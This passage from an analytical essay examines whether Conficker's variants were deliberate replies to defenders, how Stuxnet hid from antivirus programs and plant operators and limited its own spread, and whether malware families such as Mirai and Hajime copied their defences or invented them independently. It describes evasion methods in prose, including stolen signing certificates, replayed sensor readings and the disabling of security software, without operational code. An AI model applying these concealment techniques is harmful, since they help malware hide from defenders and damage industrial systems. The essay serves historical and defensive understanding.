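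The Rendon Group inferred from C's features that the worm's authors were changing it to defeat the coalition's methods. The group's history is based on interviews with 15 coalition members, who also reviewed a draft. People who have spent months fighting a worm may be quick to see its changes as replies to them. Symantec also called C a direct response, but it belonged to the coalition too, so its opinion is hardly independent. Some members doubted that the 50,000 names were a serious attempt to regain control. They thought the names were a decoy to use up the defenders' time while the worm's authors regained control through C's peer-to-peer network. In both interpretations the authors were reacting to the coalition, and the only difference is what they hoped to achieve with the names.

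### Following the news

Conficker's developers also reacted to events unrelated to the coalition. B checked its updates with MD6, a method of computing file fingerprints that the cryptographer Ron Rivest and his colleagues had entered in a competition to choose a new standard. Rivest's team published MD6 on 15 October 2008, and B appeared 75 days later.

Few computers could have had a copy of MD6 by then. Mikko Hypponen of the security firm F-Secure told a conference that he had first seen it used in Conficker, as Internet News reported in *Researchers* (2009). Conficker was therefore much less likely to have merged by accident with MD6 than with a common library such as OpenSSL.

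OWASP's *A Buffer Overflow Story*, slides by Douglas Held of the software security company Fortify, describes how his colleagues then found a buffer overflow in the published MD6 code. They were using a program to check several of the competition's entries for errors. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data than it has reserved space for, which can sometimes let an attacker take over the program. Fortify reported the problem to Rivest, whose team doubled the size of the reserved space. Brian Chess, also of Fortify, later read on a blog that Conficker now contained the corrected code. Held guessed that the attackers had been following the news.

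The repair is good evidence of a programmer at work. The overflow in the code that checks updates might have let someone else take over the botnet, but there is no sign that anyone had exploited it. Copies with the flaw were therefore spreading as well as copies without it, so selection would not have favored either. The repair is weaker evidence that Conficker's authors followed security news, because they may have downloaded the latest version of MD6 as a matter of routine. Held doesn't date the repair or name the variant that contained it.

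Hypponen gave an example from his own company, F-Secure. Conficker blocked f-secure.com, so the company published advice to use fsecure.com instead. This worked for a few days, and then Conficker blocked the new address as well. If the worm's list contained "f-secure", a copying error that deleted the hyphen would have blocked the new address but unblocked the old one. It would also be a strange coincidence for that error to occur within days of the advice. Hypponen's account would be stronger if he had identified the variant, since a date for the changed list would confirm the order of events.

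### Could the failures have gone unnoticed?

Selection could also produce a record like this. Suppose somebody released many variants with more or less arbitrary changes. Most would fail, and analysts would name only the few that spread. Those few would suit the conditions of the time, so the record would look like the work of an author who always knew what to do next.

Some of the data bear on how many variants analysts could have missed. Between late November and the end of December 2008, SRI recorded more than 13,000 Conficker infections on computers it had set up as bait. If these were a random sample, the chance that none of them came from a variant responsible for a fraction p of all infections would be

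$$(1-p)^{13000}$$

The chance that SRI would have missed a variant is about two in a million if the variant caused one in a thousand infections, and 27% if it caused one in ten thousand. SRI would therefore almost certainly have caught any moderately successful variant but could easily have missed a rare one.

Investigators could also catch a variant without recognising it as new. When B++ arrived, Porras and colleagues at first dismissed it as a repackaged B because it generated the same domain names. They found the differences only when they read the code more closely. They also had not seen so many antivirus programs fail so consistently to detect variants since an outbreak in 2007. There may well have been versions of Conficker that nobody has described.

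This argument doesn't work for C. C did not infect new machines, so it could not have become common by outcompeting other variants. It reached a Working Group member's test machine as a signed update, and that machine would presumably have accepted other signed updates too. When Porras and colleagues analyzed A and B, they could not confirm that Conficker's developers had ever used the update service. Dozens of failed updates could have come before C only if they all missed the machines that researchers were monitoring, which seems unlikely.

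Unseen failures would also not show where the changes came from. An author who releases ten versions and loses nine has still designed all ten, though less skilfully than one who succeeds the first time. Blind variation could explain the record only if the unseen versions differed by copying errors, and even a very large number of such errors would not plausibly produce a corrected version of MD6 or a compressed database of the world's internet addresses.

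A milder form of the objection, that the timing could be coincidence, is harder to dismiss. The defenders made about ten notable moves in six months, so almost any new variant would have followed one of them within a few weeks. A variant's date is therefore weak evidence that it was a response unless its features also fit the defenders' move. C's features do fit, but B's ability to spread on USB drives and guess weak passwords answered no known action by the defenders. Those features seem to have been ordinary attempts to infect more computers.

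### Who wrote it

Porras and colleagues based their view that B derives from A partly on the two programs' function prototypes, which specify the types of data each function takes and returns. They found an overlap of about 35%, which in their experience indicated closely related code. The figure is hard to interpret by itself because they gave no such figure for unrelated worms, which would also overlap somewhat if both ran on Windows. The other similarities are more persuasive. A and B check their updates in nearly the same way, generate domain names by similar methods and send almost identical requests to their servers.

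None of this proves that A and B had the same authors. The strongest evidence of a link is the two requests of 27 December 2008, which combined A's domain names with B's format. Porras and colleagues saw no others like them in their monitoring. Whoever sent the requests knew B's format before its release and could compute A's names, but researchers had already worked out those names from A's code, and a rival programmer could have done the same. The evidence linking B and C is stronger. Machines with B accepted C as a signed update, so the people who released C either held B's secret number or had help from whoever did.

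One of the requests came from Kiev, where a company called Baka Software was based. Baka sold Antivirus XP, a type of fake antivirus program called scareware that frightens people into paying for useless protection. Its installer, like Conficker A, shut down on computers with Ukrainian keyboards. Conficker A also tried to download a file from TrafficConverter.biz, a site that paid people to distribute scareware. Porras and colleagues thought that Conficker's authors might have had a connection with Baka, or might have wanted investigators to think so.

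The traffic to that site did not settle the matter. The journalist Brian Krebs recounts on his news site, KrebsOnSecurity, that Joe Stewart of the security firm SecureWorks examined the traffic records for a 12-hour period on 24 November 2008. Stewart counted more than 83 million requests from at least 179,000 addresses, all apparently for a page that did not exist. Krebs suggested that the worm's authors may have hoped to earn commissions, or that they or a competitor may have been trying to get the site shut down.

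In June 2011 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, announced raids on a group it accused of using Conficker to distribute scareware. IT World Canada reported 19 raids and 16 interviews, in which people indicated that they had used the worm this way. The FBI was investigating a scareware fraud of about the same size, but Dark Reading, in *Two Fake AV Rings Busted By FBI In 'Operation Trident Tribunal'*, noted that the FBI had not confirmed that the two cases were the same. An FBI spokeswoman told Krebs there were indications that a Conficker variant was one of the ways the scareware reached victims. Krebs also noticed that the photograph in the SBU's announcement came from an earlier, unrelated case.

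The American convictions add little about the worm. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Payment Processor for Scareware Cybercrime Ring Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison*, Mikael Patrick Sallnert, a Swede, pleaded guilty in August 2012 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and accessing a protected computer to further a fraud. He had handled about $5 million in card payments for a ring that took $71 million from some 960,000 people. The department's *Belarus Native Involved in Credit Card Processing 'Scareware' Scheme Sentenced* (2017) reports that a second payment processor, Alexander Mihailovski of Belarus, also received four years. Neither announcement mentions Conficker. Sallnert's payment services began in about August 2008, three months before the worm appeared, so the fraud cannot have depended on Conficker at first.

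Someone could also have used Conficker to distribute scareware without having written the worm. Variant E installed a fake antivirus program and Waledac, separate malware that sends spam. The Rendon Group took this as a sign that Conficker's author had given another criminal group access to the botnet, perhaps for money. The people the SBU interviewed could have been customers.

In 2011, Mark Bowden, a journalist who wrote a book about Conficker, told PBS in *Book Chronicles Fight to Save Web From Sophisticated Computer Worm* that the worm's creators were still unknown, though he thought the FBI might know who they were. By 2019, when he wrote about Conficker for the *New York Times*, he had obtained a December 2015 paper from a restricted US government journal. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) summarises Bowden's conclusion that most experts now attribute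 the worm to Ukrainian criminals who wanted a platform for theft, and that it attracted so much attention that it became "too hot to use". This would explain why such an elaborate botnet did so little. However, only a small group of readers with security clearances received the paper, and Bowden acknowledges that some experts still disagree.

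## Stuxnet's concealment and its built-in limits

Conficker attracted so much attention that its controllers apparently abandoned it. Stuxnet depended even more on secrecy, because it sabotaged industrial machinery while the operators believed the machinery was working normally. VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, reported the worm on 17 June 2010, at least a year after it began to spread.

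The *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), by Falliere, O Murchu and Chien of Symantec, is the most detailed account of the worm. Stuxnet copies itself between Windows computers on USB drives and over local networks, partly through the same Windows flaw as Conficker. It searches for computers that engineers use to program certain Siemens controllers, the small industrial computers that run machines in a plant. It alters a controller only if the controller's configuration lists at least 33 frequency converters, devices that set the speed of a motor, from a Finnish manufacturer, an Iranian one, or both. By late September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. According to Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *Stuxnet*, Iran acknowledged in November that a worm had affected its uranium-enrichment centrifuges.

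### Hiding from antivirus programs and engineers

Unlike Conficker B and C, which switched off Windows services and closed security programs, Stuxnet mostly leaves security software running and hides from it. It looks for antivirus products from nine makers, reads the version number of any it finds, and uses this to choose which legitimate program to hide its code in. With some versions of the Kaspersky and Trend Micro products, it hides inside the antivirus program itself. If it finds either of two versions of eTrust, it stops, evidently because its makers would rather leave a machine uninfected than risk detection.

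A Stuxnet driver, a program that runs deep within Windows, hides the worm's files from folder listings. Someone who opens an infected USB drive therefore sees nothing odd and may lend it to a colleague. Stuxnet also gives its drivers the same dates as neighbouring system files and restores some of its files if somebody deletes them. These features all help the worm to copy itself, so selection could in principle have favoured them.

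Stuxnet hides differently on the controllers, by replacing the library of 109 routines that Siemens's programming software uses to communicate with them. The replacement passes 93 of the routines through unchanged and intercepts the other 16. An engineer who tries to view an infected block of the controller's program gets a clean copy. If the engineer writes a new version of the main block, Stuxnet infects it on the way to the controller.

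Stuxnet's code on the controller then monitors the motors for about 13 days to confirm that they are running normally, at between 807 and 1,210 hertz. It drives them at 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes, then lets normal operation resume. About 27 days later it slows them to 2 hertz for 50 minutes. During each attack it replays earlier, normal readings to the monitoring system. It also suspends the plant's own control code, which Symantec thought would prevent a safe shutdown even if the operators realised something was wrong. The safeguard this disables protects the plant's machinery and has nothing to do with removing worms.

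Selection for copying cannot explain the concealment on the controllers, because an infected controller doesn't infect anything else. The substitute library makes up about 43% of the total size of the components Symantec lists for the March 2010 version. A copy that lost the library would spread at least as well, and perhaps better, because damaged centrifuges invite an investigation.

The choice between hiding and disabling also fits the makers' aims. Disabling is crude but durable, since a worm can close any program whose name is on a list. However, owners may notice that their updates have stopped. Hiding avoids this, but the developers have to learn how each antivirus product behaves, and the next version may undo their work. That effort makes sense for a few valuable targets.

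### The second stolen certificate

Windows trusts a driver more if it carries a known company's digital signature. A certificate from a firm such as VeriSign confirms that the signing key belongs to that company. Stuxnet's driver was unsigned in June 2009, but from January 2010 its drivers carried the signature of Realtek, a large Taiwanese maker of computer parts. The signature also gave Stuxnet some protection from defenders. Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, at first thought that nobody could revoke the certificate, because too much genuine Realtek software would stop working.

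VeriSign revoked it anyway, on 16 July 2010. The next day a researcher at the security firm ESET reported a very similar driver that carried the signature of another Taiwanese company, JMicron. Goretsky (2010), also of ESET, confirmed that JMicron had used the same certificate for its own products, so somebody had stolen it. VeriSign revoked that certificate too, on 22 July.

The developers probably built the new driver before the revocation, although it appeared within a day afterward. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet/Duqu* (2011) reports that the file's build date is 14 July, two days before VeriSign revoked the Realtek certificate. The developers could have falsified that date, though they had no obvious reason to, and the signing date is unknown. They also had little need to respond to the revocation. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions* explains that it only prevented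 new signatures, and drivers already signed with the certificate still loaded without a warning. According to eWeek's *Malware Stealing Digital Certificates Raises Security Concerns*, the certificate had expired in June anyway, so the developers would soon have needed another.

The second certificate is therefore better evidence of planning than of a fast reaction. The developers may still have been reacting to VirusBlokAda's report, which came four weeks before they built the driver.

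The JMicron driver's link to Stuxnet is also doubtful. Symantec's dossier suggests that the driver came from a fourth version of the worm that nobody had recovered. But Kaspersky's *Myrtus and Guava, Episode 4* reports that the firm's monitoring network had detected the driver only twice, once in Russia and once in Ukraine, and that its analysts could not find a worm that installed it. They later found that the code this driver inserts into other programs is identical to code in Duqu, a spying program discovered in 2011. Kaspersky concluded that the driver was probably part of a separate project by the same developers. This explains the missing worm better than Symantec's suggestion.

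Whichever project the driver belonged to, a copying error could not have produced its signature, for the same reason as with Conficker's signed updates.

### Three versions and a successor

Symantec collected 3,280 samples of Stuxnet and sorted them into three versions, which the developers had built in June 2009, March 2010 and April 2010. The March version added signed drivers, code to hide files on USB drives and a new way of spreading from those drives through an unpatched Windows flaw. It also dropped support for Windows 95 and its successors. The developers made these changes before VirusBlokAda or anyone else had publicly identified the worm, so no public countermeasure had prompted them. An earlier version, Stuxnet 0.5, came to light in 2013. *Symantec discovers 2005 US computer virus attack on Iran nuclear plants* (Arthur, 2013) dated it to 2005.

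Each copy of Stuxnet also stores a record of the computers its ancestors infected. Symantec used these records to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, at five organisations with a presence in Iran. The copies therefore varied and passed on their differences, but a longer list of past hosts did not help a copy spread.

The March version caused 69% of the 12,000 infections, although the April version was almost identical. Symantec suggested that the makers had released the March version in a better place, such as a department with laxer security, or that Symantec's own sample was skewed. In either case, the difference is not evidence that the March version was better at copying itself.

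Duqu shows that a defence can pass from one program to another without self-replication. Chien, OMurchu and Falliere report in *W32.Duqu* that it hides from antivirus products with the same code as Stuxnet, updated to handle two more recent versions of Kaspersky's product and a product called Rising. But Duqu doesn't replicate itself. Its controllers emailed it to victims in at least two cases, and it reached between six and ten organisations. Copying success therefore cannot have favoured the longer list of antivirus products, which the developers extended themselves.

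Some analysts doubted the connection between Stuxnet and Duqu. Sophos pointed out that several techniques common to both, including the use of a driver to hide files, also appear in unrelated malware. Similar techniques are therefore weak evidence of common authorship, but this objection doesn't account for shared code. Chien and colleagues concluded that Duqu's developers either wrote Stuxnet or had access to its source code, the human-readable text a program is built from. Kaspersky's analysts also found that the developers probably kept a finished driver as a master copy and changed its name and a few settings for each new operation.

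Duqu also had a certificate stolen from the Taiwanese company C-Media. It was revoked on 14 October 2011, and the developers built a new variant three days later. Unlike the JMicron driver, this variant did come after the revocation, but the developers had been updating Duqu for months and may already have planned it. Public exposure did not stop them either. Burt (2012), in *New Duqu Version Discovered in Wild by Symantec*, reported that Duqu had returned in March 2012 with altered code.

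### Limits on spreading

Like Conficker E, Stuxnet could spread only within limits that its makers had set, and Symantec's dossier describes several.

| Limit | Effect |
|---|---|
| **Final date** | Stuxnet infects no computers or USB drives after 24 June 2012 |
| **Cap on each USB drive** | Once a drive has infected three computers, Stuxnet deletes its files from the drive |
| **21-day window** | An infected computer stops infecting USB drives after 21 days |
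| **Expiry dates for network attacks** | One method of spreading stops on 1 June 2011, and the one that Conficker also used stops on 1 January 2030 |
| **"Do not infect" marker** | Stuxnet leaves a computer alone if it finds a particular number in the Windows settings |

The 2030 date hardly limits anything, but it suggests that each method of attack had an expiry setting that somebody had to fill in. The developers also adjusted these settings, since one of the few differences between the March and April versions is a later end date for spreading by USB drive.

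Suppose a worm spreads only by USB drive, each infected computer infects one drive, and people then plug that drive into ten other computers. Without the cap, each round of infection produces ten times as many new infections as the last, and the fifth round produces 100,000. With the cap, each drive infects only three computers, and the fifth round produces 243. A copy that lost the cap through an error would have about 400 times as many descendants in that round as a copy that kept it.

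Copies of Stuxnet without the cap would outnumber copies with it, even though a worm that spreads slowly may escape notice for longer. Stuxnet did spread for a year before anyone identified it, but secrecy benefits every copy, including any without the cap, while only the capped copies spread less. In biology, restraint can evolve among parasites that live in small, separate groups, because a strain that spreads unchecked ruins only its own group. Industrial plants don't meet this condition even when their networks are closed, because once an antivirus company has a sample from one plant, it can protect its customers everywhere.

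This defence does not work for the final date, because a copy that infects nothing after June 2012 gains nothing from staying hidden. As with Conficker E's deletion date, selection would favour any copy that lost the limit through an error, but such an error may never have occurred, so a limit's persistence in a worm is weak evidence about selection. The date is a one-off, like those in Conficker, and this is better evidence of design.

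A saboteur has good reasons to want these limits. Every infected computer outside the target plant increases the risk of discovery without helping the sabotage. An expiry date also ends the operation on machines the makers can no longer reach, which matters when many target computers have no internet connection. Chien and colleagues give a similar explanation for why Duqu removes itself after 30 days unless its controllers extend the period. If defenders shut down the control servers, the remaining infections will disappear before anyone finds them. The "do not infect" marker could have protected the makers' own computers, though the dossier doesn't establish what it was for.

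The limits did not confine Stuxnet to its targets. Symantec saw infected machines at more than 40,000 internet addresses in over 155 countries, and attributed this to the worm's many ways of spreading and to collaboration between the target organisations and their partners. The makers' need to contain the worm conflicted with their need to reach the computers that program controllers. Those computers are often not on any network, so the worm had to travel on USB drives, which people carry out of a plant as well as into it.

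### Who made Stuxnet

Symantec estimated that building Stuxnet could have taken five to ten core developers about six months, with other people to test and manage the work. The developers would also have needed plans of the target plant and a replica of its equipment. These requirements suggest a well-funded organisation but don't identify it.

The clues inside the worm are weaker. Its "do not infect" marker, 19790509, may stand for 9 May 1979, when Iran executed Habib Elghanian, a leader of its Jewish community. The developers also left the folder name "myrtus", Latin for myrtle, in one driver. Some readers connected it with the biblical Esther, whose Hebrew name means myrtle. But the number could be arbitrary, and "myrtus" could equally be "my RTUs", referring to the remote terminal units that industrial plants use. Symantec warned against drawing conclusions from either clue, since attackers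 would naturally want to implicate someone else.

Press reports have been more specific. Shmatikov's slides cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA, the CIA and the Israeli military may have developed Flame, a spying program possibly related to Stuxnet, as part of a campaign against Iran's nuclear programme called "Olympic Games". In April 2026 researchers at the security firm SentinelOne described Fast16, sabotage malware from 2005. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports that a leak of NSA hacking tools mentioned Fast16, and that the United States may have developed both it and Stuxnet. In *Fast16 Malware*, the security writer Schneier (2026) called Fast16 "almost certainly state-sponsored" and probably American, and wrote that its makers had used it against Iran. These attributions rest on reporting and technical inference, and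 none cites an official admission. Iran officially confirmed the damage and blamed "enemy spy services", but it was the victim and had its own reasons for accusing them.

Fast16 suggests that self-copying can also help hide sabotage. It corrupts the results of high-precision calculations. According to The Hacker News (2026), its discoverers, Kamluk and Guerrero-Saade, reported that it spreads in order to produce the same errors throughout a facility. An engineer who checked a result on a second computer would then get the same wrong answer.

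## Shared defences in other malware: copied or invented independently

Duqu hides from antivirus products in the same way as Stuxnet because its developers had Stuxnet's code, so the two programs count as one invention of this defence. Biologists similarly distinguish traits inherited from a common ancestor from traits that evolved separately. Robins and eagles both inherited their feathers, but birds and bats evolved wings separately, so only the wings are convergent. Many malware programs protect themselves, but agentless convergence requires unrelated programs to have acquired the same defence separately.

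Two programs can share a defence through common descent, imitation or independent solution. In common descent, one program contains code from the other, or both contain code from a third. In imitation, an author sees or reads about a defence in someone else's malware and writes new code that does the same thing. In an independent solution, authors who know nothing of each other's work solve the same problem in the same way. Matching code is good evidence of common descent. Imitation and independent solution are harder to tell apart because both produce different code with the same effect, and they differ in what the later author knew.

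### Five families and their surroundings

Antivirus companies group related variants of malware into families. The five in this table are well-known cases, not a representative sample.

| | Defences | Who made or ran it | Purpose | Earlier code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Storm (2007)** | Peer-to-peer control | Not identified | Spam | Used a public file-sharing protocol |
| **Beebone (2009)** | Changes its file often, blocks security firms' addresses, stops antivirus programs | Not identified | Installing other malware | None identified |
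| **GameOver Zeus (2011)** | Peer-to-peer control, with domain generation in reserve | Evgeniy Bogachev, according to a US indictment | Theft from bank accounts | Zeus |
| **Mirai (2016)** | Removes rival malware and closes the route it used | Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, who pleaded guilty | Overwhelming websites with traffic, partly for hire | Scanning code from Bashlite |
| **Hajime (2016)** | Peer-to-peer control, closes routes that rivals use | Not identified | Unclear | Little or none from Mirai |

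Beebone is the most similar to Conficker B. *Human and technical ingenuity will be required to defeat shape-shifting malware* (Walker, 2015) reports that Beebone blocks the internet addresses of security companies and prevents antivirus programs from running. It also changes form up to 19 times a day, so antivirus descriptions of it quickly go out of date. Its two components can each download a new version of the other, and a scanner has to recognise both. The FBI and Europol took down a Beebone botnet of about 12,000 computers in April 2015.

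Prosecutors have charged people over two of the families. Jha, White and Norman pleaded guilty in December 2017 to charges over the Mirai botnet. In 2014 American prosecutors accused Bogachev, a Russian, of running GameOver Zeus, but he has not been convicted. In both cases people wanted to keep control of infected machines to make money from them.

Mirai doesn't block updates or attack antivirus programs, probably because it has little need to. It infects routers, cameras and other connected devices. *Binary Analysis for Linux and IoT Malware* (Cozzi, 2020) points out that such devices might not be able to run protection comparable to a desktop computer's. Other worms are a greater threat to Mirai. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (Böck, Sundermann and colleagues, 2023) notes that its many variants compete for the same vulnerable devices. Each family's defences therefore suit its surroundings,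 but either selection or a sensible programmer would produce that fit.

### Removing rivals: mostly common descent

Mirai's author, using the name "Anna-senpai", released its source code in September 2016, according to *Mining Function Homology of Bot Loaders from Honeypot Logs* (2022). Anyone could then change a few lines and start a botnet that already had code for removing its rivals.

Cozzi studied 93,652 malicious programs for connected devices that people submitted between January 2015 and August 2018 to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. Only 363 were submitted before the Mirai outbreak of October 2016. By 2018, about 7,800 new ones were arriving each month.

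Cozzi first tried to group the programs by 146 features of their files and behaviour, such as file size and network traffic. This failed, partly because programs that crashed at once looked alike, and partly because different versions of Mirai behaved almost identically. Comparing the programs function by function worked better. (A function is a section of a program that does one job.) The results, which also appeared as a conference paper, *The tangled genealogy of IoT malware* (2020), include these counts of functions that pairs of families share:

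| Pair of families | Functions at least 90% similar |
|---|---|
| **Gafgyt and Tsunami** | 189 |
| **Gafgyt and Mirai** | 115 |
| **Mirai and Tsunami** | 63 |
| **Mirai and Hajime** | 1 |
| **Mirai and VPNFilter** | 0 |

About half of the programs partly matched source code that Cozzi found online, but only 740 matched it completely. Most malware writers apparently started from public code and changed it.

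Most programs that remove rivals as Mirai does are therefore not separate examples. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) describes a study by Griffioen and Doerr of how 39 variants infect devices and keep control of them. If all 39 inherited their rival-removing code from Mirai, they are evidence of one invention. *Classification of cyber attacks on IoT and ubiquitous computing devices* (2023) traces most malware for connected devices to three ancestors: Hydra, Mirai and Bashlite, which many analysts treat as another name for Gafgyt.

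Mirai's own defences may have been copied from earlier malware. Amalan, Smaragdakis and Viering (2026), in *MalTree*, searched MooBot and Bashlite for 37 of Mirai's functions for attacking websites, scanning for new victims and killing other programs. They found 14 in MooBot, including all the attack functions, which suggests that its author had copied Mirai and extended it. Bashlite had functions for scanning and killing but none for attacking websites. Amalan and colleagues concluded that Mirai's authors had borrowed the scanning and killing functions from Bashlite, which is two years older.

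The killing functions in a Bashlite sample could also have come from Mirai. *Mirai Beyond the Aftermath* (Joven, 2018) lists a version of Bashlite from August 2017 that contained Mirai's scanner. Only a Bashlite sample from before August 2016 that had the killing functions could rule this out. In either case, the two families share the defence because somebody copied it.

Joven also shows why descent needs checking trait by trait. Persirai, which infects internet cameras, contains code borrowed from Mirai. Its function for measuring text length matched Mirai's perfectly, and several other everyday functions had similarity scores above 0.9 out of 1. The functions for killing other programs scored only 0.32 to 0.43. Persirai's author may have rewritten Mirai's defence, or the comparison tool may have matched largely unrelated functions.

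Hajime is the best candidate for a separate origin. Böck and colleagues call it a descendant of Mirai, whereas *Tracking Mirai variants* (2018) says it borrowed only ideas or code. Cozzi's count supports the second description. Its 90% threshold would miss code that Hajime's author had rewritten heavily, but the count found 115 functions common to Mirai and Gafgyt, so a close relative of Mirai should have shared more than one function with it. Hajime's author probably wrote the defence from scratch, but may have taken the idea from Mirai.

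### Stopping antivirus programs: copied lists and copied mistakes

Windows malware faces antivirus programs, and its writers also copied from one another. Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero (2018), in *The MalSource Dataset*, collected the source code of 456 programs from 428 families, dating from 1975 to 2016, and searched it for copied passages with two tools. The first compares the structure of code, so it can spot a copy even if everything in it has been renamed. It reported 7,655 matches in C and C++ programs, but 87% were false. The second compares the text directly. Only about 6% of its matches were false, but it misses altered copies. Checking by hand left nearly 1,000 true matches from each tool.

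One match was a list of antivirus programs that both Hunatchab and Branko try to shut down, along with the code for doing so. Matching names can wrongly suggest copying, because two programmers who each wrote down the leading antivirus products of the day would list much the same ones. The order of the names is more informative. Ten names can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways, so two programmers who ordered them at random would almost never agree, although they easily could if both used alphabetical order.

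Calleja and colleagues then sorted 200 of the copied passages by purpose. Only 17 were for resisting analysis or detection, but these were by far the longest, averaging about 2,600 lines in C and C++. The longest, at 22,709 lines, was a packing tool found in both the Cairuh worm and the Hexbot botnet. Malware writers have a good reason to copy elaborate defences, because writing them takes a lot of work.

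Most pairs of programs that shared a passage of code appeared within four years of each other. Calleja and colleagues suggest that the same people may have written both programs in a pair, or that cooperating groups exchanged code. But their collection usually has only one version of each family and consists mainly of older viruses, so it can't show how common copying is in malware generally.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared solutions, because two programmers with the same problem have a reason to reach the same solution but not to make the same mistake. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MASCOT*, using the source code of 6,032 programs from the code-sharing website GitHub. They checked the 20 programs that reused the most code from Mydoom, a 2004 email worm, for two kinds of programming flaw. Half had both, compared with 6% of all the C and C++ programs.

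One of these flaws occurs in 31% of the programs, so finding it alone proves little. Li and colleagues also found their matches with the structural tool that had produced so many false ones for Calleja and colleagues. But false matches would tend to add unrelated programs to the group of 20, making the difference smaller. The high rate is therefore good evidence that malware authors copy code without checking it. Defenders can also use these flaws to trace a family whose author has renamed everything.

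Similar evidence is missing for Beebone and Conficker. Beebone arrives as a program written in Visual Basic, a simple programming language that Conficker's analysts do not mention, so its authors probably did not paste in Conficker's code. They could easily have imitated Conficker B's website blocking, which security companies described in detail in early 2009. Or both programs could have followed older malware. Walker notes that a virus called 1260 changed its form to avoid detection in about 1990.

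### Domain generation and other public ideas

Domain generation also predates Conficker. Bobax, Kraken and Torpig had used it, and so had Srizbi, the spam botnet that FireEye cut off for two weeks in 2008. Some analysts regarded Kraken as a new version of Bobax, which would make the two a single example. By January 2009 Symantec was describing the technique as increasingly popular, in an entry that *The Downadup Codex* reprints.

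Torpig tried only a few domain names, beginning with one that changed every week, whereas Conficker A computed 250 every day. This difference suggests that Conficker's developers wrote their own routine. They had probably heard of the earlier routines, because they followed security research closely enough to adopt MD6 within 75 days of its publication.

Independent invention is still possible, because the problem has few good solutions. If an address has to keep changing, the controllers and the infected machines need to calculate it from something they both already know, and the date is an obvious choice. Two competent programmers could reach this design separately, so the similarity alone is weak evidence that one copied the other.

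Conficker's signature check may also have been a response to the theft of other botnets. *The Downadup Codex* notes that criminals had stolen botnets before, and suggests that Conficker's authors expected somebody to work out their list of names. They could have learned from other people's losses without suffering any themselves, which blind selection cannot do.

Peer-to-peer control can be traced more clearly, to file-sharing software. Courts shut down the file-sharing service Napster in 2001 by acting against the company that ran its central servers, and later file-sharing systems did without central servers. Storm used the protocol of one such system, Overnet, and Hajime uses that of another, BitTorrent. Conficker C and GameOver Zeus have their own protocols. File-sharing systems faced takedowns before most botnets did, so malware authors could use an existing protocol or imitate the design.

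Conficker's attack code also came from a public tool. According to *The Downadup Codex*, the first programs to spread through the Windows flaw that Conficker exploited, in early November 2008, relied on crude attack code that worked on Chinese versions of Windows. The Metasploit project then published more reliable code, and Conficker used it against Windows 2000, Windows Server 2003 and 16 language versions of Windows XP. The author of another worm could have used the same code without ever having seen Conficker.

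Ordinary software can produce misleading matches in the same way. Calleja and colleagues found identical passages in XtremeRAT, a program for controlling other people's computers, and ClamAV, an antivirus program, because both contained Zlib, a free library for compressing data. Two malicious programs with the same library could easily look related even if they weren't.

Symantec judged overall that Conficker had few new features, but stood out for combining so many in one program. Its developers therefore mainly chose known techniques and made them work together. That is still design, but it means that fewer of the defences originated with Conficker.

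Source code can also stay in use after its author leaves. *Tracking the IoT Botnet's Bloodline* (Jeon, Kim and Lim, 2025) traces a bot called Rebirth Reborn back through Rebirth and Demon to Gafgyt. An author known as Self-Rep-NeTiS reportedly sold the code and left in about 2022, but the bot reappeared in late 2024. Jeon and colleagues treat the author's signature, which is in every version, as enough to show that one person developed them all, but buyers would have received the signature with the code. The paper also describes websites and Telegram channels that supply botnet code with setup instructions, so the next owner need not understand how its defences work.

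### Are there any independent solutions?

Simple defences are the ones most plausibly invented independently. *The Downadup Codex* reports that Conficker carries a list of internet addresses belonging to security companies and does not attack them, which may keep it away from computers that researchers have set up as bait. Mirai also skips certain addresses, including those of the US Department of Defense. But its list is different, it runs on different systems, and it appeared eight years later. Avoiding people who might investigate is also an obvious enough idea that different programmers could have had it separately. However, published analyses of Conficker had described its list long before 2016, so Mirai's authors could have read about it.

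Amnesia, a variant of Tsunami, checks whether it is running on a simulated computer. Cozzi describes this as rare in malware for such devices. The most similar program in the collection attacks the same cameras and stays on them by the same methods but has no such check, so Amnesia's author probably added it rather than inheriting it. Conficker C also has such a check, but so does much other Windows malware, and any of it could have been the model.

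Programs can also come to resemble each other by losing the same feature. Rebirth Reborn no longer contains the code that Gafgyt used to spread, and Conficker C lost the equivalent code in 2009. Jeon and colleagues think Rebirth Reborn's developer wanted a bot that was easier to control, though they admit that the developer may have lacked the skill to keep the feature. Independent losses are unsurprising, since deleting code is much easier than writing it. Different populations of cave fish have lost their eyes independently for a similar reason, because many different mutations can disrupt an eye.

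None of these studies shows how often families with the same defence are unrelated. Counting the families that share copied code gives only a minimum for how many have a common origin, because some copies may have changed too much to recognise. The count also can't show how many families developed the defence independently, because those with no matching code include some whose writers imitated the idea and some whose writers thought of it themselves.

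MalTree is the largest attempt so far to build a family tree of malware, covering 103,883 programs from 538 families. Amalan and colleagues converted each program's code, behaviour and appearance in memory into a list of numbers, and treated programs with similar numbers as relatives. They then used the dates on which VirusTotal first received the programs to check whether the tree put pairs of close relatives in the right order. It ordered 87% of the pairs correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing, and the remaining errors show how hard it is to work out which malware came from which.

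The tree was less reliable for more distant relationships. It put Akira, a type of ransomware, closer to a group of programs that steal passwords for the chat service Discord than it put Mirai to Bashlite. Amalan and colleagues attribute this to tasks the programs share, such as searching through files, rather than to shared ancestry. The tree also scattered the tools of the criminal group behind the Conti ransomware because they did different jobs, although the same people had made them and reused code among them.

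The known connections still greatly reduce the number of independent origins. Hundreds of variants that remove rival malware descend from a few programs, and the history of domain generation before Conficker includes at most four or five families whose authors could have read about one another's work. Where a defence seems to have arisen more than once, as with Hajime's, another programmer probably faced the same problem.

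## Viruses altered by accident and worms left without their authors

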